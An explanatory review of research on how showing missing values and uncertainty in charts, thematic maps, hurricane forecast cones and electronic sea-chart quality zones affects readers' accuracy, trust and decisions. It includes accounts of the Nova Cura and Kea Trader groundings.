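| Dashed outline | 4.32 | 75.4% |

Even in this task, not every annotation helped. Participants answered correctly 81.5 percent of the time with an error bar on a full bar, but an error bar on a point did no better than leaving the bar out. Song and Szafir suggest that a point or an empty outline interrupts the row and makes the bars harder to average by eye.

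The display made no significant difference when people compared trends in bar charts. Filling gaps with zeros had produced the least accurate answers about averages (75.1 percent, against 80.5 with interpolation), but it produced the most accurate answers about trends (64.3 percent, against 59.6). This advantage appeared only when the researchers counted the filled-in values as part of the data, so zeros may have helped people describe the filled-in chart without helping them describe the recorded data.

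The best display can depend on the task in other types of chart too. *Visualization of missing data* describes an experiment by Bäuerle and colleagues (2022) on parallel coordinates, a chart with a vertical axis for each variable and a line across the axes for each item. A separate axis for missing values worked best for estimating those values. Leaving the lines out worked best for spotting unusual items. For trends, both leaving them out and drawing estimates worked well.

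### Making decisions with missing values

In most of these experiments, people read a graph. Song, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration*, instead watched people make a decision. They asked 18 graduate students to invest an imaginary sum in stocks chosen from 81 real companies with disguised names. The students could use an interactive scatterplot to compare the stocks on any two of seven measures, such as price and earnings per share. The researchers had deleted some of the values.

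Nine students used a version that hid any stock missing one of the two displayed figures, and a line of text gave the number of hidden stocks. The other nine used a version that estimated the missing figure by averaging the three most similar stocks. It drew the estimate as a point with an error bar.

The students who had only the count knew that something was missing, but six of the nine said it was difficult to work out which stocks were incomplete or which figures they lacked, and all nine found it hard to compare those stocks with others. They often had to abandon their strategy and start again. The students who saw estimates tended to keep to their plans and said they felt confident in their choices. One was reassured that they had at least consciously decided whether to include or avoid a missing value.

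Song, Saket and Stasko appear to describe the same experiment in *Evaluating the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Data Exploration*. They report that students who saw estimates were significantly more aware of missing values and considered more stocks. The two groups did not differ significantly in how demanding or frustrating they found the task.

Neither paper reports whether the estimates led to better investments, so it is unclear whether the students' confidence was justified. Their method of checking gives some reason to doubt it. If an estimate followed the overall trend in the plot, they judged it reasonable and kept the stock. But an average of three similar stocks will usually lie close to the trend, even when the true figure doesn't. A company with unusual earnings would get a typical estimate, which would pass the check. Readers of AI answers run a similar risk if they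 accept a claim because it sounds plausible.

The students also disagreed about how much they wanted to see. Five of the 18, from both groups, wanted details about a missing value only on request. Four who saw error bars wanted them to show a 95 percent confidence interval. The bars showed a standard deviation, but the program did not explain this. One student said that a 95 percent label might make them more willing to choose a stock shown with error bars. The experiment had only 18 students, who did not normally buy stocks, so it is better evidence of how people reason than of how common that reasoning is.

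Showing estimates for missing values does not always make people more confident. Sarma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data*, asked 202 people to judge averages and trends in scatterplots. Some values were "missing at random", which in statistics means that the chance of a gap depends on other recorded values. For example, if expensive cars more often lack a figure for fuel consumption, the average for the remaining cars may be wrong for cars overall. One version of the plots left out incomplete points. Others showed estimates, some with a 95 percent interval and some as an animation of possible values.

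For averages, showing the uncertainty of the estimates may have reduced bias (error in a consistent direction), but it also made people's answers less precise. For trends, only the animation had even a small chance of improving answers. People were less certain of their answers with every display of uncertainty than with plots that omitted incomplete points.

Song and Szafir had found the opposite in line graphs, where people were less confident when missing values were left as gaps than when estimates were joined to the line. The type of chart may explain the difference, because a missing value visibly breaks a line, whereas readers can't see where a scatterplot is missing a point and so have little reason to doubt what they see.

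## Does showing uncertainty on a map change what readers believe?

Readers can lose trust in a map and still believe a pattern they see on it. Someone shown a crime map with blurred symbols may call it inaccurate and still conclude that crime is higher in the north. Researchers have mostly studied trust and belief in patterns separately. They measure trust by asking people to rate a map, and they study belief in patterns by testing whether people see or act on a pattern that the data are too uncertain to support.

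### Trust in maps with blurred symbols

The cartographer Timothy Prestby defines trust in a map as the willingness to depend on it, expecting that it is accurate and that acting on it will do no harm. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used Prestby's questionnaire to test whether showing uncertainty raises or lowers this trust.

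The participants were 161 adults in the United States. Each saw six maps of US states, on subjects such as binge drinking, animal cruelty offences and carbon dioxide emissions. The size of the circle on each state showed its value. Of the participants, 82 saw only sharp circles, while the other 79 saw circles with three degrees of blur. People in earlier experiments had found blur a logical symbol for uncertainty. According to the legend, blurrier circles stood for estimates from smaller or more variable samples.

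The values on the maps were real, but the researchers made up the uncertainty. Real sampling error tends to be larger in states with few people, which would have made it hard to separate the effect of the blur from the effect of geography. The researchers instead assigned uncertainty levels at random within each region of the country. On each blurred map, about 70 percent of the states had the same level of uncertainty (low, moderate or high), and each person in the blurred group saw two maps for each of these levels.

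After each map, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well twelve adjectives described it. Five were about accuracy, such as "correct" and "error-free", and seven were about dependability, such as "honest", "fair" and "reliable". The researchers averaged the twelve ratings and rounded the average to a whole number.

The blurred maps got lower ratings, with an odds ratio of 0.372. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a reader has a 60 percent chance of giving a sharp map a score of 5 or more, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.372 gives odds of 0.558 for a blurred map, which is a chance of 0.558/1.558, or 36 percent. Under the statistical model's assumptions, the same ratio applies to every cutoff on the scale, such as a score of 6 or more.

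The paper reports that participants were 62.8 percent "less likely" to give a higher rating, but that figure is the drop in the odds, not the probability. In the example, a 62.8 percent drop in probability would leave a 22 percent chance, not 36. The table applies each reported ratio to the same invented starting point.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Chance of a score of 5 or more, if it is 60% for the first map |
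|---|---|---|
| Sharp map, then any blurred map | 0.372 | 36% |
| Sharp map, then mostly low uncertainty | 0.614 (not significant) | 48% |
| Mostly low, then mostly moderate uncertainty | 0.473 | 42% |
| Mostly low, then mostly high uncertainty | 0.324 | 33% |

Trust fell further when more of the map was uncertain. Srivastava and colleagues call low uncertainty "trust-neutral" because trust in maps with mostly low uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust in sharp maps. But the estimated trust was still lower, and with about 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate fall. The experiment did not support the researchers' other prediction, that a little uncertainty would raise trust by making the map seem honest.

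The same people saw all three kinds of blurred map, which also complicates the comparison between levels. Someone who had just rated a fairly sharp map may have marked down the next one for looking worse. A newspaper reader who sees only one blurred map can't make that comparison.

### Accuracy and honesty

Ratings fell most for "error-free", "correct" and "accurate". Ratings of "fair" and "honest" did not differ significantly between the groups. Readers apparently doubted the data but neither blamed the mapmaker nor gave the mapmaker credit for openness.

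In ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust...* (2026), Varun Srivastava describes a dilemma for anyone who publishes maps. If showing uncertainty lowers trust in the map and does nothing for the mapmaker's reputation, "there's no reward for including it".

However, the experiment was unlikely to show whether readers think better of mapmakers who show uncertainty. People who saw maps without it had no way of knowing that the mapmaker could have shown how reliable each estimate was, so they had no reason to think less of the mapmaker for leaving it out. Every map also named its data source, such as the Census Bureau or the FBI, which may have been enough to convince many readers that the map was honest. Participants also gave their ratings right after seeing each map, but a publisher's reputation may depend more on what happens months later, when a map that showed no uncertainty turns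 out to be wrong.

The participants did not have to decide anything, so the experiment can't show whether lower trust would have changed what they did. It also did not test whether they still believed the patterns on the maps. The researchers note that their most uncertain maps were extreme, since a mapmaker with such poor data for most states might not publish a map at all.

Other ways of expressing uncertainty may not reduce trust. Srivastava and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) in which weather forecasts with a range of likely values led to better precautions than single-value forecasts and kept people's trust. The experiment measured trust by whether people said they would use the same type of forecast again. When Padilla and colleagues (2022) showed people several forecasts of COVID-19 cases on one chart, trust rose with the number of forecasts, then levelled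 off and even declined as the chart grew more complex.

### Four ways to colour an uncertain map

A striking pattern on a map can also mislead people who have no particular view of the map's quality. The risk is greatest on a choropleth map, which colours each region by a value such as its unemployment rate. A rate gets the same solid colour whether it comes from a survey of twenty people or twenty thousand. Small samples produce extreme rates by chance, so thinly populated counties often get the darkest and the lightest colours.

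Mason, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation*, argue that a good display should prevent this without asking readers to do any statistics. It should make patterns easier to see the stronger the evidence for them, and hide patterns that could easily be due to chance. They call this suppression. To compare displays, they drew maps of Iowa with simulated temperatures that formed a wave across the state. In one version, the measurements were precise, and in the other, the errors were so large that the wave had little support. The two versions looked identical on plain choropleth maps.

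Mapmakers have tried three main ways of adding uncertainty to the colours:

| Display | How it works | A county with a very uncertain value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable colour map | Hue gives the value and saturation gives its uncertainty | A pale version of its usual colour |
| Value-suppressing palette | The number of different colours shrinks as uncertainty grows | The same greyish colour as other very uncertain counties |
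| Pixel map | Small cells fill the county, each coloured by a random draw from the range of plausible values | A speckled mixture of colours |

Two-variable maps, which the US Census Bureau began to use in the 1970s, are the oldest of the three. They are hard to read because each colour represents two values. Sabburg, Woodley and Mengersen (2021), in *A Data- and Task- Oriented Design Framework for Bivariate Communication of Uncertainty*, cite earlier advice to use no more than nine colours, because with more, readers would have to memorise the legend. On the map of Iowa, the two-variable colours had the opposite of the intended effect, making the wave look stronger when the errors were large.

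*Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes* (Correll, Moritz and Heer, 2018) proposed a palette that uses more colours for values known with confidence and fewer for uncertain ones. It might have eight colours for the most certain values, four for the next level, then two, and a single grey for the least certain. Measurements of 20 and 22 degrees would then look different if both were precise, but the same if both were very rough. In an online experiment, people gave more weight to uncertainty when making decisions with this palette than with a traditional two-variable map.

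The result depends heavily on where the mapmaker sets the uncertainty levels. Mason and colleagues drew the precise Iowa data twice with a value-suppressing palette. They set one map's uncertainty scale using what they already knew about the data, and the other's to run from the smallest to the largest uncertainty in the dataset. The wave was visible on the first map but not on the second, although both showed the same accurate data. With an automatic scale, the palette can hide a pattern because some counties are slightly less certain than others.

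A display that gives each region a single colour also can't always show both whether each region changed and whether regions differ from each other. Suppose unemployment rose by 1.5 points in one county and fell by 1.5 points in another, and each figure has a standard error of 1 point. Neither change differs significantly from zero at the usual 95 percent level, which would take about 1.96 points. But the gap between the two counties is 3 points with a standard error of 1.41, which is significant. Giving both counties the colour for "no change" hides that difference, while giving them different colours may lead readers to conclude that both changes are real.

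The pixel map, which Lucchesi and Wikle devised in 2017, leaves more of this judgement to the reader. If a county has an estimated average of 20 degrees and a standard error of half a degree, nearly all its cells will show values between 19 and 21, and the county will look almost uniform. If the standard error is 5 degrees, the cells will mostly range from 10 to 30, and so will those of a neighbouring county with an average of 22, so the two will look mottled and hard to tell apart. On the pixel map of Iowa, the wave that was clear in the precise data disappeared in the poor data. When Sabburg and colleagues reviewed the method in 2021, nobody had yet tested how well it worked for readers.

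### A colour-blindness test for uncertain maps

Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) carried out such a test in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*. They borrowed the design of the Ishihara plates that opticians use, in which people with normal colour vision can see a number among coloured dots but people with colour blindness can't. In their version, the uncertainty of the data makes the number disappear.

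Each plate had about 1,000 dots, and about a fifth of them formed a digit. Each dot represented a region on a map, with an estimated value and a standard deviation that described its uncertainty. The researchers varied *D*, the difference between the average value of the digit and that of the background, from 0 to 4, and *V*, the standard deviation of every dot on the plate, from 1 to 5. A digit has strong support when *D* is large and *V* is small, but could easily be due to chance when *D* is small and *V* is large.

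They drew every combination in five ways: as a plain choropleth, with two-variable colours, with a value-suppressing palette, as a pixel map with 50 draws for each dot, and as a "transparency map". The transparency map overlays the pixel map's draws as see-through layers, so each dot has a single blended colour. The 137 participants looked at each of the resulting 125 plates and chose a digit from 0 to 9 or answered that they saw none.

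The researchers wanted people to see a digit when a statistical test would detect a difference, and to miss it otherwise. For comparison, they ran two tests on simulated data of the same kind. A *t*-test checks whether two groups have different averages, given how much the values vary. Moran's *I* measures whether neighbouring places tend to have similar values, which is closer to what someone does when looking for a shape on a map.

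The table shows how uncertainty affected people's success, averaged over the values of *D*. The second column gives the reported coefficients as odds ratios.

| Display | Change in the odds of naming the digit for each extra unit of *V* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choropleth | × 1.20 (not significant) | The digit stayed equally visible |
| Two-variable colours | × 0.96 (not significant) | The digit stayed equally visible |
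| Value-suppressing palette | × 0.08 | The digit vanished at the highest uncertainty |
| Pixel map | × 0.50 | The digit faded gradually |
| Transparency map | × 0.55 | The digit faded gradually |

The plain choropleth was bound to fail because its colours do not depend on *V*. More surprisingly, two-variable colours did no better. They became paler as uncertainty grew, but the dots of the digit still differed from the dots around them, and people could read the digit just as often.

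The value-suppressing palette has the strongest effect in the table, mostly because of *V* = 5, where every dot on the plate had the same colour and nobody could see a digit, however large the difference. At lower levels of uncertainty, the palette mainly interfered when *D* was 1. At *V* = 5 it also hid digits that had good support, since statistical tests still found a difference when *D* was 3 or 4, so a reader of such a map would miss a real pattern.

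People's readings of the pixel and transparency maps came closest to the test results, but the match was only rough. People missed digits that the tests detected when uncertainty was low, and saw digits that the tests did not detect when it was high. Because the two displays performed alike, Mason and colleagues conclude that what matters is drawing on the whole range of plausible values, whether the map shows those values separately or blends them. A practical drawback of blending is that the mixed colours may not match anything in the legend.

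These results may not apply fully to real maps. All the dots on a plate were equally uncertain, whereas on most maps some regions are much better measured than others. Two-variable colours might be more useful there, since a reader could compare strong colours with pale ones. The plates also had no legend, and the participants did not know that the colours were related to uncertainty. On the other hand, the researchers set the scales for the two-variable and value-suppressing palettes with full knowledge of the data, which mapmakers rarely have.

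The experiment measured what people saw, which can differ from what they would believe. A reader of a two-variable map may see a pattern in pale colours, check the legend and decide to ignore it. Mason and colleagues reply that a display that requires such reasoning defeats the purpose of drawing a picture. That standard is reasonable for a map people glance at in the news, but it may be too strict for one a planner studies for an hour.

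When *D* was 0, the digit did not differ from the background, so the display showed only noise. Participants named a digit only about 3 percent of the time in this case, with similar rates for all five displays. The differences between displays therefore concern patterns that were in the simulated data but were too weak, given the uncertainty, for a statistical test to confirm.

### Choosing places from a map

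Ndlovu, Shrestha and Harrison (2023), in *Taken By Surprise?*, gave 300 people interactive maps of US counties and asked them to choose places, a more realistic task than reading digits. One group saw a plain choropleth of rates. Another saw a "surprise map", which colours each county by how unexpected its rate is, given its population. A third saw a value-suppressing palette that combined the two, so that counties with unsurprising rates were harder to tell apart.

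The calculation of surprise accounts for rates varying more in small populations. If half the country is vaccinated, a county of 50 people will differ from that by 10 points or more about one time in five by chance. In a county of 5,000 people, chance would almost never produce a difference that large. A plain choropleth gives both counties the same dark colour, while a surprise map highlights only the larger county.

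The researchers had real data on COVID-19 vaccination and poverty, but in a pilot with 30 people, participants' political opinions about vaccines interfered with the task. For the main experiment, the researchers relabelled the data as sales of a product. Participants picked the five best or five worst counties for sales, then wrote about where they would concentrate their marketing.

People chose counties with larger populations when they used surprise maps than when they used plain maps, so they were less drawn to extreme rates in tiny counties. With the vaccination data, people found counties with higher rates when they used the value-suppressing palette, but they found the lowest rates best with the plain map. With the poverty data, the three maps led to similar choices of the worst counties. People who used the palette also agreed more about which counties to pick.

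The participants' written answers suggest that many did not understand the maps. Some used only one or two of the three measures (rate, population and surprise). Others assumed that a dark colour meant a high or low sales rate even when it stood for surprise. The maps may have steered people away from poorly supported figures without making them aware that the figures were uncertain. This can help, because such a map works even for readers who ignore the legend, but those readers can't tell when the mapmaker has suppressed something they needed.

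The experiment also had no correct answer to judge people's choices by. A populous county is usually a safer choice for a marketing team, but the researchers did not measure whether people's choices would have led to more sales.

### Should trust fall when the data are poor?

In their review, Mason and colleagues object to judging displays by how much people trust them. If a map shows poor data, readers ought to trust it less, and a display that keeps their trust high has failed. They warn that measuring success by trust leads researchers to recommend hiding uncertainty when readers most need to know about it.

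For *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2019) surveyed and interviewed people who make charts. According to the summary by Mason and colleagues, only a quarter of those surveyed showed uncertainty in at least half of their charts, and some left it out because it might make readers trust their conclusions less. Several interviewees thought that their readers did not need to see uncertainty because they trusted the author. One compared this to patients accepting information from a doctor they trust. Another had worked for an organisation that the public distrusted and that wanted its charts to look especially authoritative.

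The fall in trust that Srivastava's group measured may therefore be good news. Readers rated a map lower when its legend showed that most of its estimates were poor, but barely did so when most were good. They mainly doubted its accuracy, which is what the blur was meant to convey, and their lower ratings of "accurate" were correct, at least for the invented uncertainty.

Trust still matters, because a reader who dismisses a flood map for looking vague also loses the parts that are well measured, and may turn to a map that looks more certain but has worse data. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022) proposes "calibrated trust" as the goal, meaning that readers evaluate information critically instead of accepting or dismissing it unconditionally. It suggests that very low trust discourages critical thinking just as very high trust does. Hiding uncertainty may also damage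 trust in the long run. Mason and colleagues cite a study of anti-mask Facebook groups during the COVID-19 pandemic, whose members argued persuasively by pointing to uncertainty that mask supporters had ignored.

A single rating for a whole map can't show whether trust is calibrated. If a map has reliable figures for 24 states and unreliable figures for another 24, one reader might rely on the first group and disregard the second, while another vaguely doubts all 48. Both might rate the map 4 out of 7, but only the first reader has learned something useful from the blur. The lower quality ratings people gave to graphs with visible gaps have the same limitation. To separate the two readers, an experiment would have to ask about individual states and check whether people accept the reliable figures more often than the unreliable ones. None of these map experiments used this measure of discrimination.

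### The edge of the hurricane cone

Showing uncertainty can also give readers false beliefs. Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Uncertainty Visualization*, warn that it may not improve judgement or trust. A well-known case is the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws on its forecast maps. The cone starts at the storm's present position and widens along its expected path over the next five days. Its width is based on the errors of past forecasts, and the centre of the storm stays inside it about 60 to 70 percent of the time.

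The storm's centre leaves the forecast cone in roughly one case in three. Wind, rain and flooding also reach far beyond the centre, so a town outside the cone can suffer badly even when the forecast of the path is right. Risk changes gradually across the cone's edge, and two towns a few kilometres apart on either side of it face almost the same danger. But the map shows the edge as a sharp line, and some readers think that places outside it are safe.

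The cone widens because forecasts become less accurate further ahead, but readers can also take it to mean that the storm is growing. Ruginski and colleagues (2016) showed each person one of five displays: three versions of the cone, a single path without uncertainty, or many possible paths. People's judgements of the damage to an oil rig depended on which display they saw. In further experiments, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people could mistake the width of the cone for the size of the storm.

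However, asking about damage is an awkward way to test whether readers understand a map of a storm's possible paths. Mason and colleagues point out that to answer "correctly" in one of the 2017 experiments, participants had to assume that a rig more likely to be hit would not necessarily suffer more damage, while in the other they had to assume the opposite. The cone does not show the storm's strength, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable guesses.

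A set of possible paths avoids the sharp edge and, like a pixel map, shows how widely the outcomes vary. In the 2017 experiments, it gave people a better idea of where the storm was likely to go. But it also led people to think a rig on one of the lines was in more danger than a rig between them, even when the rig between them was closer to the middle of the forecast and so more likely to be hit.

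## How well do mariners use the reliability marks on sea charts?

The hurricane cone reaches millions of people with no training in reading it, whereas the reliability overlay on sea charts is for professional navigators, who can lose a ship if they trust poor data.

Many ships navigate by an Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS), a screen that shows the ship's GPS position on a digital chart. Officers can switch many of the chart's layers on and off, including one that divides the sea into Zones of Confidence. The hydrographic office that makes the chart grades each zone on the quality of its depth data.

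### What the grades mean

The definitions below come from the Dutch Safety Board's *Digital navigation* (2017). The depth errors are for water charted as 30 metres deep.

| Grade | Symbol | Position error | Depth error at 30 m | Search of the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Six stars | Up to 5 m | Up to 0.8 m | Complete; surveyors found all significant features |
| A2 | Five stars | Up to 20 m | Up to 1.6 m | Complete; surveyors found all significant features |
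| B | Four stars | Up to 50 m | Up to 1.6 m | Incomplete; uncharted dangers are unlikely but possible |
| C | Three stars | Up to 500 m | Up to 3.5 m | Incomplete; expect some wrong depths |
| D | Two stars | Worse than C | Worse than C | Incomplete; expect some badly wrong depths |
| U | The letter U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The depth error can be up to half a metre plus 1 percent of the depth in an A1 zone, and 2 metres plus 5 percent in a C zone. Suppose a ship needs 10 metres of water, including a safety margin, and the chart shows 12. In an A1 zone the error is at most about 0.6 metres, so the depth should be at least 11.4 metres and the ship can pass. In a C zone the error can reach 2.6 metres, which could leave only 9.4. The navigator there also has to stay more than 500 metres from any danger on the chart, because its charted position may be wrong by that much.

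Empty water on a chart also means different things in different zones. In an A1 zone, surveyors searched the whole seabed, so the lack of a rock symbol is close to a true absence of rocks. In a C zone, the lack of a symbol is a data gap, because there may be a rock that nobody has found.

Grade D covers data that are known to be poor or that nobody can assess for lack of information. Grade U covers data that the hydrographic office has not yet assessed, which could be good or very poor. Neither grade gives the navigator a number to use in calculations.

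### What is wrong with the stars

ECDIS displays a zone's grade by repeating a rounded outline with stars inside it across the zone. Ware and Kastrisios (2022), in *Evaluating Countable Texture Elements to Represent Bathymetric Uncertainty*, list several faults in this design. Because more stars mean better data, the marks are heaviest over the safest water and lightest over the most doubtful. (IPCC climate maps do the opposite and leave robust results free of lines.) The number of stars also doesn't match the name of the grade. The symbols are so large and far apart that a small zone may not have room for one, and they clutter a chart already full of depths, lights and buoys.

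Kastrisios and Ware (2021), in *S-57 CATZOC to S-101 QoBD*, add that the stars dominate the screen in the darker colour schemes that officers use at dusk and at night. The Dutch Safety Board also found that the layer obscured the chart if officers left it on all the time. The Board considers it good practice to switch the layer on briefly while planning a voyage, then off again. An officer who forgets to switch it on sees nothing on the screen to suggest that one part of the chart is less reliable than another.

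### The grounding of the Nova Cura

On 20 April 2016, the Dutch freighter Nova Cura was carrying 4,400 tonnes of steel products through the Mytilini Strait, between the Greek island of Lesbos and Turkey. At 9:55 in the morning it ran onto Lamnas Reef at operating speed and became a total loss. The ship's electronic chart display (ECDIS) showed a depth of 112 metres at that spot and the reef about 400 metres further north.

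The Greek hydrographic service had surveyed the strait in 1967. In 2004 it made a digital chart from the old paper one, without a new survey, and gave it grade U because the data were old. The grade was in the ECDIS, but the layer that shows it is off by default. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the captain and the second mate did not know the chart's grade, and the crew were unfamiliar with the idea of grading. The captain had 26 years' experience at sea, and the officers had taken an ECDIS training course.

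The second mate had planned a route west of Lesbos. When the destination changed, the captain switched to a route north of the island that was two hours shorter, but he did not repeat the full planning. On the morning of the accident, the first mate pointed out that a turning point on the new route was close to the reef. The captain moved it from 415 metres away to between 500 and 600. The Board estimates that the ship stayed about 400 metres from the reef's charted position, which is almost exactly the size of the chart's error.

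The crew also missed other clues. The strait lies on the border between a Greek chart and a Turkish one, and on the screen the shallow water on the Turkish side stopped abruptly at the join. Reefs do not end along national borders, so the straight edge was a sign of missing data, but the crew did not find it unusual. Two lighthouses on Lesbos use coloured sectors to warn of the reef, and the ship grounded where the red and green sectors overlap. Printed sailing directions described the danger. A British paper chart made using satellite images showed shallow water where the ship struck, but the Nova Cura was certified to navigate without paper charts.

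It is uncertain how much the grade alone would have helped. If the officers had switched on the layer, they would have seen the letter U, which gives no estimate of how far the reef might be from its charted position. Grade C would have been more useful, since its 500-metre position error is larger than the distance they kept. U could still have prompted them to check the sailing directions or choose the longer route. The Board concluded that the ship would not have been in that position if the crew had prepared properly for the new route.

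The Board held the crew only partly responsible. A paper chart always includes a diagram of the surveys behind it, while ECDIS users have to look for this information. The Board argued that a modern screen, precise GPS and the ability to zoom in make old data look accurate, and that hydrographic offices encourage this mistake when they convert old charts. It recommended that the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets the standards for charts, impose conditions on the age and reliability of the data in digital charts and work to reduce the number with grade U.

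### A warning that stayed on the screen

The Nova Cura's officers never saw the grade, but the crew of the Kea Trader, a container ship almost 185 metres long, had a warning in front of them for most of a day. The ship ran onto Recif Durand, a reef in the South Pacific, shortly before one in the morning on 12 July 2017. The Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *Safety investigation into the grounding of the Maltese registered container ship* (2018) describes the accident.

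The chart had grade D. The ECDIS displayed a "caution area" alarm about 23 hours before the grounding, when the ship entered the area the chart covered. The chart also carried a message that its positions did not match the coordinate system GPS uses. The caution message appeared during successive watches, and the officers largely overlooked it. The investigators suggest that a message that stays on the screen for many hours without consequence may come to seem unimportant.

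The second mate had noticed the reef symbol when he changed the route. He zoomed in, saw that the ship would pass about 0.6 nautical miles (1,100 metres) from it, and judged this safe. That is more than twice the distance grade C calls for, but grade D has no upper limit. The reef is also about 1,100 metres across, while the chart showed it as a single symbol. Zooming in made the gap look wide on the screen but did not make the chart more accurate.

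The ship's audible alarm was silent as well. Someone had switched it off, reportedly because it was distracting near the coast and in harbour approaches, and nobody had switched it back on. The system's log recorded an approaching rock five minutes and again two minutes before the grounding, but the investigators found no evidence that the screen displayed an alarm. *ECDIS application and usability*, by the Danish maritime accident investigators (DMAIB), describes officers responding routinely and passively to ECDIS alerts, which they see often and many of which they consider irrelevant.

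Accident reports can't show how often the grades work, because no one investigates when an officer sees two stars and steers well clear of a reef.

### What mariners say they use

The IHO had surveyed mariners directly a few years earlier. Its *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012) analyses 574 replies from professional and leisure mariners in many countries. About three-quarters of the respondents had more than ten years' experience.

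| Information about data quality | Share who said they used it | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of past surveys on a paper chart | 73% | 405 |
| Zone of Confidence diagram on a paper chart | 75% | 109 |
| Zone of Confidence layer on an electronic chart | 23% | 193 |

The last two rows concern the same grades, so the IHO concluded that mariners disliked the digital display, not the grades themselves. That may be right, but the questionnaire exaggerates the contrast. Only people who said their paper charts had such a diagram were asked whether they used it. This excluded anyone who had never noticed the diagram, which raised the share of users. The answers are also self-reported, and some people may have claimed to check more than they did.

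The share of mariners who used the electronic layer hardly varied with years at sea. Among those who ignored the diagrams on paper charts, the most common reason was that they had sailed the same route many times. The most common reason people wrote in their own words was that they trusted the charts to be correct.

The questionnaire also asked people whether they knew what a mark meant, then asked those who said yes to explain it. Nearly everyone could explain "Dredged to", which gives the depth of a dredged channel. Of the 76 percent who said they understood the dotted line around a danger, only 44 percent explained it correctly. A depth printed in upright figures instead of slanting ones is less reliable, but only 36 percent of those who said they knew this mark explained it correctly. Many of the others thought it meant a different unit of measurement. The electronic charts also stored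 data quality details under codes such as HORACC, for horizontal accuracy, which only 24 percent said they understood.

"Rep'd (1999)" labels a danger that someone reported in 1999, but the marking was strict, and people got credit only if they added that nobody had confirmed it. Most left this out, though a mariner who does so may still keep away from the danger. The answers about training were clearer, with 66 percent feeling they had received too little on data quality and 78 percent wanting more.

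Mariners' experience evidently did not make up for a signal that they had to switch on and that got in their way when they did. Casual readers would not necessarily do even worse. They have no professional duty to check and are less likely to learn a set of symbols, but a designer can show them a signal without being asked. They also may not have the long record of uneventful voyages that leads an experienced officer to trust a chart. The accident reports and the questionnaire do not show which of these differences matters more.

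### Lines and dots that readers can count

Christos Kastrisios and Colin Ware, of the Center for Coastal and Ocean Mapping at the University of New Hampshire, designed two replacements for the stars. They used the grades of the next generation of charts, which run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Both designs are see-through textures that show the grade by the number of lines or dots in each repeated unit. One uses diagonal lines, which are single for grade 1, paired for grade 2, and so on. The other uses clusters of one to five dots. The texture gets denser as the data get worse, so poor data stand out and well-surveyed water stays fairly clear. Unassessed areas have a grid of horizontal and vertical lines to distinguish them from areas with a known error.

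The researchers compared these textures with three designs that used colour. One covered the zones with opaque colours, ranging from cold colours for good data to warm colours for bad data. Another used one transparent yellow in five strengths. The third combined transparent colours with a texture.

In an online survey, 94 people who work with charts rated the designs and ranked them from best to worst. UNH/CCOM's *Data Quality Indicators for bathymetric data on ECDIS display* (2022) reports that 86 of them had experience at sea, including 51 with more than ten years. The lines were the favourite, with 44.2 percent of first places on the daytime display and 37.2 percent on the dusk display, according to the IHO's *User survey results on five alternative QoBD coding schemes*. Lines and dots together took 70.9 percent of first places by day and 60.5 percent at dusk.

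Ware and Kastrisios then tested 26 students in a laboratory. Each student looked at an invented chart for two seconds. A cursor appeared for one second at a random position, and the student pressed a key to give the grade there. Everyone did this 20 times with each design while a legend was on the screen. In a second experiment, they looked at the legend for 30 seconds before each block of ten charts and then worked from memory.

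| Design | Mariners' ranking (day) | Speed with a legend | Speed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | First | Slower than dots and opaque colours | Not significantly slower than dots |
| Dots | Second | Fastest | Fastest |
| Opaque colours | Third | Not significantly slower than dots | Slower than dots |
| Colour with texture | Among the lowest | Slower than dots | Slower than dots |
| See-through yellow | Among the lowest | Slowest | Slowest |

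The mariners' favourite was therefore one of the slower designs to read when a legend was available. In that experiment, the students made many more errors with the see-through yellow than with the other four designs, including lines and dots, which had low error rates that did not differ significantly. Mariners had ranked colour with texture near the bottom, but the students read it far more accurately than the see-through yellow.

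Oddly, many survey respondents rated the opaque colours highly for not interfering with the chart, although these colours completely hide the shades of blue that indicate depth. Ware and Kastrisios suspect that some people who liked colour did not judge each quality separately. Mariners who answered the IHO's questionnaire had also tended to favour colour, as an overlay that they could switch on when they wanted it.

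In the one survey question that had a correct answer, respondents saw a chart with a single grade and had to name it. Kastrisios and Ware (2022), in *Subjective and Objective Evaluation of Data Quality Visualization Methods on Navigational Charts*, report that people made many more errors with the colour designs in this task than in the laboratory, while the countable textures worked well in both. The students' practice may explain part of the difference. A patch of yellow is also hard to grade without a paler or stronger yellow beside it, whereas dots can be counted without a comparison. Officers face this problem whenever they zoom in until one zone fills the screen.

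These experiments did not test the stars, so they do not show whether either texture works better. They also measured only how well students read a grade. The students did not plan a route, so it remains unknown whether a clearer mark would make an officer keep further from a reef.

### What the new chart standard has adopted

S-101, the IHO's new standard for electronic charts, replaces the grades A1 to D with the numbers 1 to 5 but keeps the limits on error behind them. It also keeps the grade U and adds a grade O for ocean deeper than 200 metres, where the seabed is no threat to ships. The IHO's *Quality of Bathymetric Data Temporal Variation* (2024) states that quality zones are mandatory wherever charts at a scale of 1:700,000 or more detailed contain depth data.

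IHO working groups have decided against using the stars in S-101 but have taken longer to choose a replacement. In late September 2023, both new textures were added to an alternate catalogue of chart symbols, and the group in charge of S-101 expected a laboratory in Singapore to test them in simulators and at sea, according to UNH/CCOM's *Innovative Approaches to Support Precision Navigation*. The IHO's report on a September 2025 meeting, *Combined 10th Meeting of ENC Working Group and 16th Meeting of S-101* (2025), records no decision to make either texture the standard display.

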